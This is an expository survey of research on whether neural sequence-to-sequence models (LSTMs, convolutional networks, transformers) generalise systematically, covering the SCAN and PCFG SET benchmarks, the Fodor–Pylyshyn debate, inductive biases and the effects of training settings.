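# Whether neural sequence-to-sequence models generalise systematically without built-in priors

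## What is systematic generalisation, and what counts as a built-in prior?

Systematic generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts by knowing the parts and how they combine. In the usual example, from human language, someone who has just learned an invented verb, "to dax", can immediately follow the instructions "dax twice" or "sing and dax", although nobody has used those phrases before. Lake and Baroni (2018), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, turned this thought experiment into a test for sequence-to-sequence models, neural networks that read one sequence of tokens (words or other symbols) and write another. Such a model might translate a sentence or turn a command into the actions that carry it out. Researchers have argued ever since about whether these models can generalise this way when neither their architecture nor their training procedure was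 designed for it.

### How the models turn input into output

Most of the experiments use three families of model, which share a basic design. The model replaces each input token with an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts. An encoder converts the embeddings into internal vectors. A decoder then writes the output one token at a time, at each step assigning a probability to every possible next token. Training compares the decoder's output with the correct sequence and adjusts the network's weights, the strengths of its internal connections, to reduce the error. This procedure does not specify that "twice" is an operation that applies to any verb.

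A recurrent network processes a command one word at a time, using each word and the previous state to update a single state vector. After "jump twice", that vector represents the whole command. The decoder starts from it and produces JUMP, JUMP and an end marker. Most modern versions, such as the long short-term memory network (LSTM), add gates, which are learned controls on how much each unit keeps and how much it takes in. Many also have attention. As Baroni explains in *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019), attention stores the encoder's state at every word and lets the decoder assign new weights to those states at each step, so the whole command no longer has to pass through one vector.

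Convolutional models process all positions in parallel. A filter slides along the sequence and computes a new vector for each position from a small window, often three neighbouring tokens. Further layers widen the part of the sequence that each vector reflects. Because the filter performs the same calculation everywhere, designers add a position embedding to each token to record its place in the sequence. Attention connects the decoder to the encoder in these models too.

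The transformer uses self-attention instead of recurrence or windows. Each self-attention layer computes, for every position, weights over the other positions and adds in a mixture of their vectors according to those weights. A feed-forward layer then transforms each position separately. Self-attention alone does not take order into account, so "walk after jump" and "jump after walk" would yield the same set of vectors. Transformers therefore need a position encoding, either learned or computed from sine waves. This matters for long inputs, because their later positions may have encodings that were not used in training.

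### Compositionality, systematicity and productivity

The tests are based on the principle of compositionality, which holds that the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and on how syntax combines them. Alone, the principle rules nothing out. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, note that someone could satisfy it by treating every sentence as one indivisible part with its own meaning. They therefore translate the principle into several separate tests of behaviour, two of which matter most here.

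A system is systematic if, when it can process some combinations of parts, it can also process the others of the same form. For example, someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat". Hupkes and colleagues test a model for systematicity by presenting two words together that never occur together in the training data. Each word occurs there without the other, and the pairing is plausible given the rest of the data. Productivity is the ability to correctly handle inputs or outputs that are longer or more deeply nested than any in training. Whether people are productive is more contested than whether they are systematic, since nobody can show that a language really contains infinitely many sentences. "Compositional generalisation" is a broader term for success on new combinations of parts that each appeared in training.

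New combinations differ in how far they depart from the training data. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, revive a scale for this that Robert Hadley proposed in 1994. A learner trained on "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim" needs only weak systematicity to process "Mary loves John", because Mary has already appeared as a subject and John as an object. Quasi-systematicity extends this to embedded clauses. Strong systematicity requires using a word in a syntactic position it never occupied in training, such as processing "dax twice" after seeing "dax" only by itself.

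Whether an experiment requires any of this depends on its split, the division of a dataset into training and test examples. A random split assigns examples by chance. The test command "look around left twice and jump right twice" may then be new even though both halves occur in training, alone and inside other commands. A model can score well on such a split by exploiting close resemblance to training examples, so a high score is weak evidence of systematic generalisation. A compositional split keeps chosen combinations out of training. The experimenter might leave in the bare command "jump", a primitive (a word with a simple meaning that other words modify or combine), and remove every longer command that contains it. *Compositional Generalization with Grounded Language Models* (2024) describes this as the typical test of systematicity, in which the same items appear in training and test,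 but the test combinations are absent from training. Experimenters usually report exact-match accuracy, the share of test items whose whole output sequence is correct, so one wrong action makes an item count as incorrect.

### The 1988 argument and the early replies

The debate over systematicity predates sequence-to-sequence models. In the 1980s, connectionists proposed to explain the mind through networks of simple units joined by weighted connections. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that thought is systematic. They argued that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. More generally, a mind that can represent aRb (a stands in relation R to b) can also represent bRa. They were willing to bet that the same holds for animals, and that one able to learn to pick the picture with the square larger than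 the triangle could also learn the reverse.

Someone who learned a language by memorising a phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Real minds are never "punctate" in this way. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that this regularity needs an explanation, and the only one they saw was that mental representations have parts. The thoughts aRb and bRa have the same parts in a different arrangement, and each part means roughly the same thing in both.

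Symbolic systems are said to generalise systematically by default. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate this with "Ann introduced Bill to Claire", stored as I(a,b,c). To build that formula, a system needs symbols for the relation and the three people, plus a rule that allows any person in any slot. The same rule also yields I(b,a,c), "Bill introduced Ann to Claire". Inference works the same way: replacing a with a variable gives "someone introduced Bill to Claire", and the operation applies to every formula of that shape. "By default" means only that a symbolic system would need an extra rule to restrict the first slot to Ann. By contrast, in a network with one unit for aRb and another for bRa, a modeller can include either unit without the other because nothing links them.

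Fodor and Pylyshyn did not deny that a network could run a symbolic program. They thought that connectionism would then describe the hardware of the mind and leave its psychology symbolic. Paul Smolensky, a leading connectionist, rejected that division of labour and maintained that networks can have constituents of their own, spread over many units. The technical basis is the tensor product representation, which Smolensky set out in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*. Each role in a structure gets a vector r, and whatever fills the role gets a vector f. Binding a filler to its role means multiplying every number in f by every number in r, which gives a grid of products written f⊗r. The whole structure is the sum of its bindings. For the sentence about John and the girl this would be

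s = john⊗agent + loves⊗relation + girl⊗patient

"The girl loves John" has the same parts as "John loves the girl" but a different representation, because the two nouns have swapped roles. The parts can also be recovered from the representation. If the role vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other, multiplying s by the agent vector returns john, because the other terms vanish. If the role vectors are only linearly independent, a slightly less direct version of the same operation works. As the number of roles approaches the number of role units, the role vectors become harder to tell apart and retrieval gradually gets worse.

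This answers the charge that networks cannot have constituent structure. It gives less support to the claim that they would develop it, since a person chose the scheme of roles and the binding operation. Goodale and Mascarenhas stress that Smolensky himself accepted that it takes considerable ingenuity to bring out in a network what a symbolic architecture provides almost automatically.

Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, found a flaw in the logic of the attack. It begins with networks that have one unit per concept and extends its conclusion to all networks, including those that implement a symbolic machine. Such networks are possible and do combine meanings, so the argument as stated wrongly rules them out. Chalmers traced the error to the assumption that a concept must sit in one fixed place, when a distributed pattern for "John" can vary with the role John plays.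 A defender may reply that the argument was only ever about systems without symbolic constituents, which would exempt these networks, but Chalmers thought that version assumes what it should prove. His objection succeeds only against the claim that compositional meaning is impossible in such systems, and he granted that distributed representations allow it but do not guarantee it.

### Behaviour and representation

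Goodale and Mascarenhas show that faultless behaviour can leave systematicity unexplained. They use the example of minds whose language has exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A table with four entries handles all of them without error, but nothing about a table explains why it has four entries and not three.

Vegner and colleagues distinguish behavioural systematicity, which is correct output on new combinations, from representational systematicity, which means that the system builds its internal states out of reusable parts. The 1988 argument was about representations, but most benchmarks since then measure behaviour, including many whose designers present them as a response to that argument.

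Psychologists know that a subject can pass a test without having the ability it is meant to measure, or fail despite having it. In one task, an animal sees a pair of identical red shapes and must choose a pair of identical blue shapes over a mixed pair. Researchers took success as a sign that the animal grasped sameness, until later experiments showed that certain animals were responding to the amount of variety in the display. Young children may fail a test of something they understand because they are distracted. A neural network can likewise pass by using a shortcut, or fail because a later component distorts what an earlier one represented correctly.

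Good performance is therefore evidence about a model's representations only when the task has no easier solution, and Vegner and colleagues want it backed by mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a trained network. Interpretability findings also need careful reading, because a model can encode information without using it. They describe a transformer trained on a task that involved recombining hidden variables. Researchers could decode the variables from its internal activations, but the model failed on unfamiliar combinations until they attached a second network that took the decoded variables as explicit input.

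### What "without built-in priors" can mean

A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one answer over others that also fit the training data. Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What they do when in doubt*, point out that if f(3) = 6, then f(4) could be 6, 7 or 8 under a simple rule, and any other number under some rule. A learner with no bias could not choose among them. The held-out verb poses the same problem. A learner that has met "jump" only in isolation might reasonably conclude, as Baroni remarks, that "jump" behaves differently from other verbs and does not combine, and the training data cannot refute this. Every compositional split therefore partly tests the learner's inductive bias.

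Ordinary networks have strong biases, which differ between architectures. Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained each type of network 100 times from different random starting points. In one task, the only training example mapped forty copies of one symbol to forty copies of another. When the input length changed, the LSTMs adjusted the output length to match in at least 99% of runs, while convolutional networks and transformers nearly always still produced forty symbols. Another task was a small version of "dax twice". The networks learned 40 symbols and saw 36 of them combined with "thrice". On the remaining four, 75% of the convolutional networks tripled the output every time, 82% of the transformers ignored "thrice" every time, and no LSTM followed either rule consistently. When only six symbols had appeared with "thrice", no network generalised perfectly.

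Nobody put these preferences in deliberately, so "without built-in priors" must still allow for some biases. Baroni even calls gates, attention and the encoder-decoder split "strong structural priors", and says that modern networks are not blank slates. A workable definition counts an inductive bias as a built-in prior only if someone adds it on purpose, through the architecture or the training procedure, to favour compositional solutions. A standard model is a recurrent, convolutional or transformer model trained in the ordinary way without such a prior. Because the definition depends on designers' intentions, it leaves some borderline cases, which differ for each component of a model.

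Some architectures clearly contain a built-in prior, such as recursive networks that combine words along a parse tree supplied by the modeller. Hupkes and colleagues class these networks as compositional by design. Tensor product networks also contain a built-in prior. Gates, convolution and attention do not count as built-in priors, because their inventors designed them to improve sequence processing in general. It is less clear whether a small change, such as a different position encoding, counts when a researcher adopts it because it helps on a compositional test.

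A training procedure can build in a prior. Gradually adjusting weights to fit input-output pairs does not count as one, but adding a training signal that directs the network's attention to the right words at the right steps does. Researchers disagree about meta-learning, in which a network trains on many small tasks so that it can solve a new one from a few examples. The network may be an unmodified transformer, but every training item is a small exercise in composition. Goodale and Mascarenhas argue that the best-known version is a kind of pretraining, which would make it a matter of data rather than training procedure.

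More training examples, or more varied ones, give the learner evidence without changing its bias, so by the definition they are not built-in priors. The distinction is less clear when someone writes examples specifically to demonstrate the rule being tested. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) observes that a model's success after training on vast amounts of text may reflect either the model's bias or patterns in the text, so the paper's experiments use training data consistent with more than one rule.

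**Hyperparameters** are settings such as the number of layers, the learning rate and dropout (randomly switching off units during training). They alter a model's bias without anyone intending it. Kharitonov and Chaabouni found that changing network size reversed a preference in only 3 of 136 settings, but low dropout shifted learners away from rules based on nested structure and towards rules based on linear position. Tuning hyperparameters for general performance is ordinary practice, but choosing the settings that score best on the compositional test is harder to classify, because that choice uses knowledge of the desired generalisation.

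### Can represent, does learn, must have

People in this debate often conflate three claims about standard networks: that they can represent a systematic solution, that ordinary training finds one, and that the architecture guarantees one.

Few dispute that neural networks can represent a systematic solution. Chalmers notes that they can implement Turing machines with arbitrarily large finite memory, and Fodor and Pylyshyn conceded this. Suitable weights exist, whether or not any training run would find them.

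Meeting the 1988 argument requires a guarantee that the network will be systematic. Test scores can't provide one, because another run or dataset might give a different result. In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni announced that a meta-trained transformer had met the challenge. Goodale and Mascarenhas disputed the model's accuracy, but also objected that accuracy was the wrong kind of evidence, because Lake and Baroni had given no reason why such a network has to be systematic.

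Whether ordinary training produces a systematic solution has to be tested by experiment, and the result can vary with the data, the settings and the random starting weights. Hupkes and colleagues describe an early case from 2018 in which Adam Liška and colleagues had recurrent networks memorise a set of small lookup tables and then apply several in succession. They trained many networks from different starting weights, and a very small fraction composed the tables correctly, which shows that the networks could implement the solution but usually didn't learn it.

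## What did the first tests on recurrent networks find?

Testing for systematicity requires knowing exactly which combinations the training data contain, and natural language is too large and irregular for that. Lake and Baroni therefore built a miniature language. Their dataset, SCAN, pairs navigation commands such as "walk left twice" with the actions that carry them out. The name stands for "Simplified version of the CommAI Navigation tasks", which were earlier exercises for artificial agents. SCAN became a standard benchmark, and *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) still uses two of its splits.

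### The commands and what they mean

SCAN has thirteen words and six actions, and its grammar builds commands in layers. Each of four verbs ("walk", "look", "run" and "jump") can take "left" or "right", which gives eight directed phrases. "Turn left" and "turn right" make ten. Either "opposite" or "around" can go inside any of these, as in "jump opposite left", so there are thirty phrases with a direction. The four bare verbs bring the total to 34. Each phrase can stand alone or take "twice" or "thrice", which makes 102 clauses. A command is one clause, or two clauses joined by "and" or "after", so the number of possible commands is

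102 + 2 × 102² = 20,910

A joined pair cannot become part of a larger pair, which keeps the language finite. The longest commands have nine words.

A fixed set of rules, called the interpretation function, turns each command into actions. A bare verb becomes the matching action, so "jump" becomes JUMP. A direction adds a turn before the action, so "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP. "Opposite" puts two turns before the action, and "around" alternates the turn and the action four times. "Twice" and "thrice" repeat the phrase they follow. "And" keeps the two clauses in order, while "after" swaps them. "Turn" has no action of its own, so "turn left" becomes LTURN.

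Take "jump opposite left twice after walk around right":

1. "After" divides the command into "jump opposite left twice" and "walk around right", and puts the second clause first.
2. "Walk around right" becomes RTURN WALK RTURN WALK RTURN WALK RTURN WALK.
3. "Jump opposite left" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP.
4. "Twice" repeats that result: LTURN LTURN JUMP LTURN LTURN JUMP.
5. The full output is RTURN WALK RTURN WALK RTURN WALK RTURN WALK LTURN LTURN JUMP LTURN LTURN JUMP.

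The steps are the same for every verb. Someone who had worked out the rules from "walk", "look" and "run" would need to learn only that "jump" means JUMP to interpret every command containing "jump". The networks received only commands and their action sequences, not the grammar or the rules.

### Random splits and longer outputs

Lake and Baroni trained LSTMs, gated recurrent units (GRUs, a similar design with fewer gates) and simple recurrent networks, which have no gates. They varied the use of attention, the number and size of layers, and dropout, which gave 180 configurations, and ran each one five times on every experiment. For each split, they report results for the best configuration on that split and for the best overall, a two-layer LSTM with 200 units per layer and no attention. They chose both by test score, which biases the reported results in the networks' favour.

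Trained on a random 80% of the commands, the configuration that did best on this test averaged 99.8% exact-match accuracy, and the one that did best overall averaged 99.7%. When Lake and Baroni cut the training set to 1% of the commands, about 210, the overall-best network got roughly 5% of new commands right. It got 54% right when trained on 2% of the commands and about 93% when trained on 4%.

They stress that generalising from about 840 commands to some 20,000 is a real success. But SCAN has only 102 clauses. Even with 2% of commands in training, every clause in the test commands had appeared in the training set, eight times on average. The network mostly had to join clauses that it could already interpret.

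A second split tested productivity by training on the 16,990 commands that need at most 22 actions and testing on the other 3,920, which need 24 to 48. The best configuration on this split averaged 20.8%, and the one that did best across the experiments averaged 13.8%. The latter succeeded almost only on the shortest test outputs, and its accuracy dropped sharply between 25 and 26 actions. Forcing the decoder to continue to the correct length raised the best score to 60.2%, so stopping too early explained only some of the errors.

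### "Turn left" and "jump"

In the third experiment, which came closest to the "dax" example, one primitive appeared in training only as a bare command. Lake and Baroni repeated that command until it made up about 10% of training presentations, to make sure the network learned it.

When the held-out command was "turn left", the configuration that did best on that test reached 90.3% accuracy, and the one that did best overall reached 90.0%. When the held-out command was "jump", the accuracies were 1.2% and 0.08%.

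Part of the gap comes from how much each split removes from training. TensorFlow's *scan* catalogue page lists 1,208 test commands for "turn left" and 7,706 for "jump". The totals differ because "turn left" appears as a phrase in only three of the grammar's 102 clauses (alone, with "twice" and with "thrice"), while "jump" appears in 21. The "turn left" network still trained on "turn around left", "turn right" and "walk left", so it had seen both words of the held-out phrase in other commands, whereas the "jump" network had seen "jump" in only one context.

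Lake and Baroni give more weight to an explanation based on the output actions. LTURN occurs throughout the training data, even for commands that don't contain "turn left". For example, "walk left and jump left" produces LTURN WALK LTURN JUMP. The decoder is therefore often trained to produce LTURN before and after other actions. In the "jump" split, JUMP appears in training only as a complete output, with nothing before it and an end marker after it. In the run they examined, the network got only two composed "jump" commands right, "jump and run opposite right" and "jump and walk around left thrice". Both outputs begin with a single JUMP, and the start of the output is the only position where JUMP appeared in training.

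The encoder also represented "jump" as unlike the other verbs. Lake and Baroni compared the final encoder states for different commands using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. "Run" was close to "look" (0.73) and "walk" (0.65), and "run twice" was close to "look twice" (0.72). The nearest command to "jump" was "run", at only 0.15, and the nearest to "jump twice" was "walk and walk", at 0.19. This is because the embedding of "jump" changes during training only in response to errors on the bare command. Any vector that the network can tell apart from the others is enough to produce a lone JUMP, so no error pushes "jump" towards the other verbs, and what the network learned about "run twice" does not carry over to "jump twice".

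The network's errors on "turn left" followed an odd pattern. In the median run, all 45 were on conjunctions in which one clause was "turn left" or "turn left thrice". The network correctly interpreted "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left", and it is hard to imagine a person who could understand only the first. The 90% score was also not typical of recurrent networks. Auersperger and Pecina (2021), in *Solving SCAN Tasks with Data Augmentation and Input Embeddings*, trained an LSTM with attention from 25 random starts. It averaged 49.55% on "turn left" and 0.11% on "jump", so there was still a large gap between the two tasks, but the "turn left" score was much lower.

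Lake and Baroni themselves raised the objection that a network might have no evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking, so they added some composed "jump" commands to training. With 4 added commands, accuracy on the rest was 4.1%. It rose to 15.3% with 8, 70.2% with 16 and 89.9% with 32. They concluded that missing evidence could not be the whole explanation, since a learner with a general rule should not need so many examples.

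In a small English-French translation task, a network trained on data that included a thousand repetitions of "I am daxy" correctly translated only one of eight new sentences containing "daxy", such as "you are not daxy". It got all eight right with the familiar adjective "tired".

### Recombining familiar words

The isolated representation of "jump" suggests another explanation for the failure. Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018), in *Rearranging the Familiar*, argued that the split may measure how quickly a network can learn a useful embedding for a new word, rather than how well it composes words it knows. They designed new splits in which every word is common in training and only a combination is missing. They tested the overall-best LSTM from the first study, again with five runs per split.

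| Held-out phrase | Examples left in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "jump around right" | "walk around right", "jump around left" | 98.43% |
| any verb + "opposite right" | "jump opposite left", "walk right" | 47.62% |
| any verb + "right" | "jump left", "walk around right" | 23.49% |
| any verb + "around right" | "jump around left", "walk right" | 2.46% |

The first and last rows both use the test phrase "jump around right". When the network had trained on "around right" with the other three verbs, it extended the phrase to "jump" almost perfectly. When it had trained on "around" and "right" only separately, it almost always failed. Poor embeddings for new words cannot explain this difference. The network also got fewer than a quarter of the commands right when "right" directly followed the verb, even though these phrases were shorter than the ones it had trained on.

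Loula and colleagues suggest that memory plays some part, since "opposite" needs two turns and "around" needs four. In one case the network interpreted "jump right after walk around right" correctly but, given "walk around right" by itself, turned left once instead of right. The middle rows are weak evidence because the "opposite right" score had a standard deviation of almost 18 points across runs, and Auersperger and Pecina got close to zero on that split with their attention model. They also got zero on "around right", so the most important failure replicated.

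Training on "around right" with a single verb was enough for the network to perform nearly perfectly on "jump around right". When Loula and colleagues added individual commands of this kind instead of the full set of about 1,100, accuracy reached about 70% with 64 commands and peaked at 512. This is efficient learning by the standards of neural networks, but it is gradual. Loula and colleagues took the gradual improvement as a sign that the network was accumulating evidence about particular cases rather than combining two rules that the training data already illustrated.

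### Better training, and what SCAN rewards

The first study trained every network for a fixed number of steps, which may continue training after a network has reached its best performance. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, set aside a tenth of the training examples as a validation set and used accuracy on it to decide when to stop. Those examples followed the training distribution, so the held-out combinations did not influence when training stopped.

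| Split | Lake and Baroni, best configuration | Bastings and colleagues, GRU with attention |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Longer outputs | 20.8% | 18.1% |
| "Turn left" | 90.3% | 59.1% |
| "Jump" | 1.2% | 12.5% |

An average of 12.5% on "jump" is still a failure, but accuracy rose sharply when Bastings and colleagues added composed examples. With one composed "jump" command in training, the attention GRU reached 58.2% on the others, and with four it reached 80.3%, compared with 0.1% and 4.1% for the first study's network. A GRU without attention reached 0.2% with the same single example. *More systematic than claimed* (2018) likewise reports that standard attention models did far better than the original results on some SCAN tasks, and that results varied widely between random starts and between training durations. So the slow improvement in the first study, which Lake and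 Baroni had used to answer the objection about missing evidence, depended heavily on the choice of network and training procedure.

The translation result weakened even more. In a small test of eight sentences, the attention GRU translated 70.8% of the "daxy" sentences into French correctly, against 62.5% for the same sentences with "tired", so the new adjective was no harder than the familiar one.

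Bastings and colleagues also argued that a good SCAN score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the decoder has little need for its previous outputs. If it tracks its position in the command, it can translate each part in turn and count repetitions. To test this, they removed the connection that feeds each output action back into the decoder. Without it, the attention GRU still scored 100% on the random split, and its accuracy on "turn left" rose from 59.1% to 90.8%.

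They then reversed the task in NACS, where the network receives actions and must write a command that would produce them. Four left turns could be "turn around left" or "turn opposite left twice", so the decoder must keep track of which command it has begun to finish it correctly. On a random split of NACS, the restricted GRU fell to 51.2%. The ordinary attention GRU scored 99.8% on that split but zero on the "jump" split.

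This makes a good case that SCAN does not require a model to keep track of its own output. The broader claim that SCAN favours simpler models has mixed support. Cutting the connection helped the GRU on "turn left" but lowered an attention LSTM's score from 83.8% to 57.6% and the GRU's "jump" score from 12.5% to 0.7%.

Auersperger and Pecina later suspected that a model could solve the existing splits with little composition, by attending to the right input word and looking up its action. Their alternative split holds out every command containing "around left twice" or "around right twice". Neither "around" nor "twice" has its own action, so a model must combine two operations instead of substituting one word for another. A standard attention model scored about 10%. Their modified model, which had reached 98.9% on the "jump" split and 99.8% on the "around right" split, did no better.

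### What near-zero accuracy shows

Lake and Baroni inferred that these networks lack the ability to extract systematic rules, such as the rule that "x twice" is translated by repeating the translation of x. The same LSTM configuration scored 99.7% on the random split, so it has the capacity to interpret nearly all of SCAN, including "jump" commands, with the right weights. Ordinary training on the "jump" split did not find such weights in any of 180 configurations. This is strong evidence about what these recurrent networks tend to learn from these data, and it shows that their architecture does not guarantee systematicity. The finding does not extend to every standard model. Dessì and Baroni (2019) report far better results with a convolutional network in *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs*, though small transformers still scored zero on "jump" in *Critical Windows of Complexity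 Control* (2026).

Exact-match accuracy also gives little information about what went wrong. A network that answered "jump twice" with WALK WALK would have applied "twice" correctly but got the verb wrong, and it would score zero, the same as a network that output nonsense.

Baroni also points out that the training data cannot refute a learner that treats "jump" as an exception. Such a learner has some reason to do so, because SCAN's other primitive commands do not all behave alike. "Walk" can take "left", but "turn left" cannot take a second direction. This makes failure on "jump left" more defensible than failure on "jump twice", since every other primitive command combines with "twice". A built-in prior can remove the ambiguity. Li (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, proves that one specially designed network must succeed on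 "jump", under simplifying assumptions about its attention and output length. The proof relies on a penalty that forces all four verbs to share a single syntactic representation, which the ordinary LSTM lacked according to the cosine measurements.

Lake and Baroni only suspected that people would have no trouble with the "jump" task. Lake, Linzen and Baroni (2019), in *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions*, later confirmed that people can learn similar instructions from a handful of examples. But they also found that people bring biases to the task, including the expectation that each word has one meaning and that different words have different meanings. The comparison therefore shows that people and recurrent networks make different assumptions when the data are ambiguous, not that the networks missed something the data made clear.

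The "around right" split avoids the objection about new words, but its training data has a different gap. SCAN has two directions, and "around" occurs only with "left" in training. A learner could therefore treat "around left" as an idiom for four left turns and fit every training example. "Opposite" and the bare verbs provide evidence against this reading, because they show left and right behaving as mirror images. A learner with a bias towards symmetry could use that evidence, but the recurrent networks lacked this bias.

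Both splits therefore require a network to form a general category from very few members, with three other verbs in one split and only one other direction in the other. With so few verbs, a network can easily store "run twice", "walk twice" and "look twice" as separate facts. These first experiments did not test what happens when the language has many more verbs.

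## Do convolutional networks and transformers do better, and how much depends on training settings?

Dessì and Baroni found that a convolutional model scored much higher than recurrent networks on two SCAN splits. The model had been built for machine translation, and they trained it on SCAN without changing its design. On the "jump" split, where training contains "jump" only as a bare command, it averaged 69.2% exact-match accuracy, compared with 12.5% for the best recurrent result at the time. On the "around right" split, where the two words never occur together in training, it averaged 56.7%, compared with 2.5%.

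### Convolution and self-attention on SCAN

The network that scored 69.2% had about the same error rate for every word in SCAN's commands. Each SCAN rule belongs to one word, so if the network had learned some rules and missed others, such as learning "twice" but not "thrice", its errors would have clustered on commands containing particular words. Dessì and Baroni also found pairs of commands that differ in a single verb, where the network got one right and the other wrong. It correctly executed "jump left after walk", but for "jump left after run" it left out the jump. It correctly executed "run around right" but stopped too early on "walk around right". "Walk" and "run" occur in the same contexts throughout SCAN, so any rule that covers one covers the other. Dessì and Baroni concluded that the network had generalised considerably without anything like a rule, and that the line between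 pattern matching and composition may be less sharp than participants in the debate had assumed.

They tried about 2,500 configurations and, like Lake and Baroni, reported the one with the best test accuracy on each split. The best configuration across all splits reached 60.7% on "jump" and 53.3% on "around right". Accuracy also varied widely between random starts. It is unclear which design feature helped. The decoder has attention in every layer, and removing it from some layers usually lowered the two compositional scores while barely affecting the random split. The best width for the convolutional window differed between splits, with wide windows working better on "jump" and a single-token decoder window working best on "around right".

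Transformers show almost the opposite pattern of results. In *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?*, Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov (2021) trained an ordinary transformer on the same splits and again reported the configuration with the best test score.

| Model | "Jump" | "Around right" |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| GRU with attention | 12.5% | not tested |
| Convolutional network | 69.2% | 56.7% |
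| Transformer | 3.4% | 97.6% |

A standard transformer nearly solves the split that uses only familiar words, scoring 97.6% where recurrent networks had their most important failure. The convolutional network handles most of the longer "jump" commands, even though its embedding of "jump", like the LSTM's, changes only in response to errors on the bare command. The isolated embedding, given earlier as the explanation for the LSTM's failure on "jump", therefore cannot be the whole reason why LSTMs and transformers fail there.

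### Five tests on string operations

SCAN has only thirteen words and limited nesting, so Hupkes and colleagues built a larger artificial language, PCFG SET, in which each command applies operations to strings of symbols. Six of the operations take one string and four take two. In "echo remove_first D K , E F", "remove_first" discards D K and leaves E F, and "echo" then repeats the last symbol, giving E F F. Operations can nest to any depth. The dataset has about 100,000 commands over 520 symbols, and Hupkes and colleagues matched the commands' lengths and depths to those of English sentences in a translation corpus.

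They trained a two-layer LSTM with attention, a fifteen-layer convolutional network and a six-layer transformer, with three runs of each, and applied five tests.

The systematicity test held out four pairs of adjacent operations. Training could include "repeat reverse remove_second A B , C D" but never "repeat remove_second A B , C D", whose answer is A B A B. For the productivity test, models trained on commands with up to eight operations and were tested on commands with nine to 35.

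Substitutivity is the principle that replacing a word with a synonym leaves the meaning of the whole expression unchanged. To test this, Hupkes and colleagues gave some operations a second name, so that "swap F G H" and "swap_syn F G H" both mean H G F. They measured how often a model produced identical outputs for the two versions, whether or not those outputs were correct. In the harder variant, the second name appeared in training only in commands with a single operation, much as "jump" does in SCAN.

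Localism concerns whether a model computes the meaning of a phrase from the meanings of its immediate parts. The test compares the model's output for a whole command, such as "reverse echo A B C D E", with its output when it works in steps, first solving "echo A B C D E" and then "reverse A B C D E E". The most common errors came in steps like the second, where the string is longer than the five-symbol maximum in the training commands. The LSTM's accuracy fell to zero on nearly every operation at six symbols, so it had learned something closer to reversing strings of up to five symbols than to reversing strings of any length.

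The overgeneralisation test checks whether a model prefers rules while it learns. By the rules, "reverse echo A B C" gives C C B A, but Hupkes and colleagues changed the answer to A B C C in a few training examples. They then tracked the share of these exceptions for which a model gave the rule-based answer during training, and recorded the highest value.

| Test | LSTM | Convolutional | Transformer |
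|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 79% | 85% | 92% |
| Systematicity | 53% | 56% | 72% |
| Productivity | 30% | 31% | 50% |
| Substitutivity, both names equally common | 80% | 95% | 98% |
| Substitutivity, second name only in simple commands | 60% | 58% | 90% |
| Localism | 46% | 59% | 54% |
| Overgeneralisation | 68% | 79% | 88% |

No ranking of the architectures holds across tests. The transformer leads on every test here except localism, but on SCAN's "jump" split it was far behind the convolutional network. The transformer's 90% agreement on the harder synonym test is less impressive than it looks, because most of that agreement came from getting both versions right. When at least one of the two outputs was wrong, they matched only 34% of the time.

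All three models lost 20 points or more between the random split and the systematicity test. Hupkes and colleagues suggest that the models learned some frequent pairs of operations as single units, which works on a random split, where every pair occurs in training, but fails when a pair is missing from training. The researchers also warn against treating the scores as facts about the three architectures, because they took their settings from translation work and did not tune them.

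### Changing the settings one at a time

Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) showed that this warning was justified in *The Devil is in the Detail*. They noted that most published transformer baselines used standard translation settings, and tested what happens when those settings change. They used SCAN and PCFG SET, as well as COGS, which pairs English sentences with logical formulas, and CFQ, which pairs questions with database queries.

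**Early stopping** ends training once validation performance stops improving. The original COGS baseline used it and scored 35%. Csordás and colleagues switched it off in the original code, changed nothing else, and got 65%. The baseline was also sensitive to the random seed, scoring only 2.5% with a different one. On PCFG SET, Csordás and colleagues extended training from 25 passes through the data to about 237. The productivity score rose from 50% to 65% and the systematicity score from 72% to 87%.

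**Embedding scaling** sets the magnitude of the vectors that enter the first layer. A transformer adds a word embedding E to a position embedding P. The baselines used √d·E + P, where d is the number of entries in each vector. Csordás and colleagues used E + P/√d and different starting values for E. With the same number of training steps, the old scaling gave 78% on COGS, no scaling gave 62% and the new scaling gave 80%. On PCFG productivity, the results in the same order were 47%, 63% and 65%. Csordás and colleagues credit longer training for the rise from 50% to 65%, but their long runs with the old scaling averaged only 47% and varied widely, so scaling must have contributed.

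With **relative positions**, the model adjusts attention according to the distance between two tokens, instead of using a position embedding to label a token as, say, the 26th in the sequence.

The Universal Transformer uses **shared layers**, meaning that every layer has the same weights. An ordinary transformer might learn to carry out "reverse" in its second layer and "echo" in its third. It would then fail on a command that needs "echo" before "reverse", because neither layer has learned the other's operation. With shared weights, an operation learned once is available in every layer.

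| Test | Earlier baseline | Retrained transformer | Relative positions | Shared layers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCFG productivity | 50% | 65% | unstable | 78% | 85% |
| PCFG systematicity | 72% | 87% | 89% | 93% | 96% |
| COGS | 35% | 80% | 81% | 78% | 77% |
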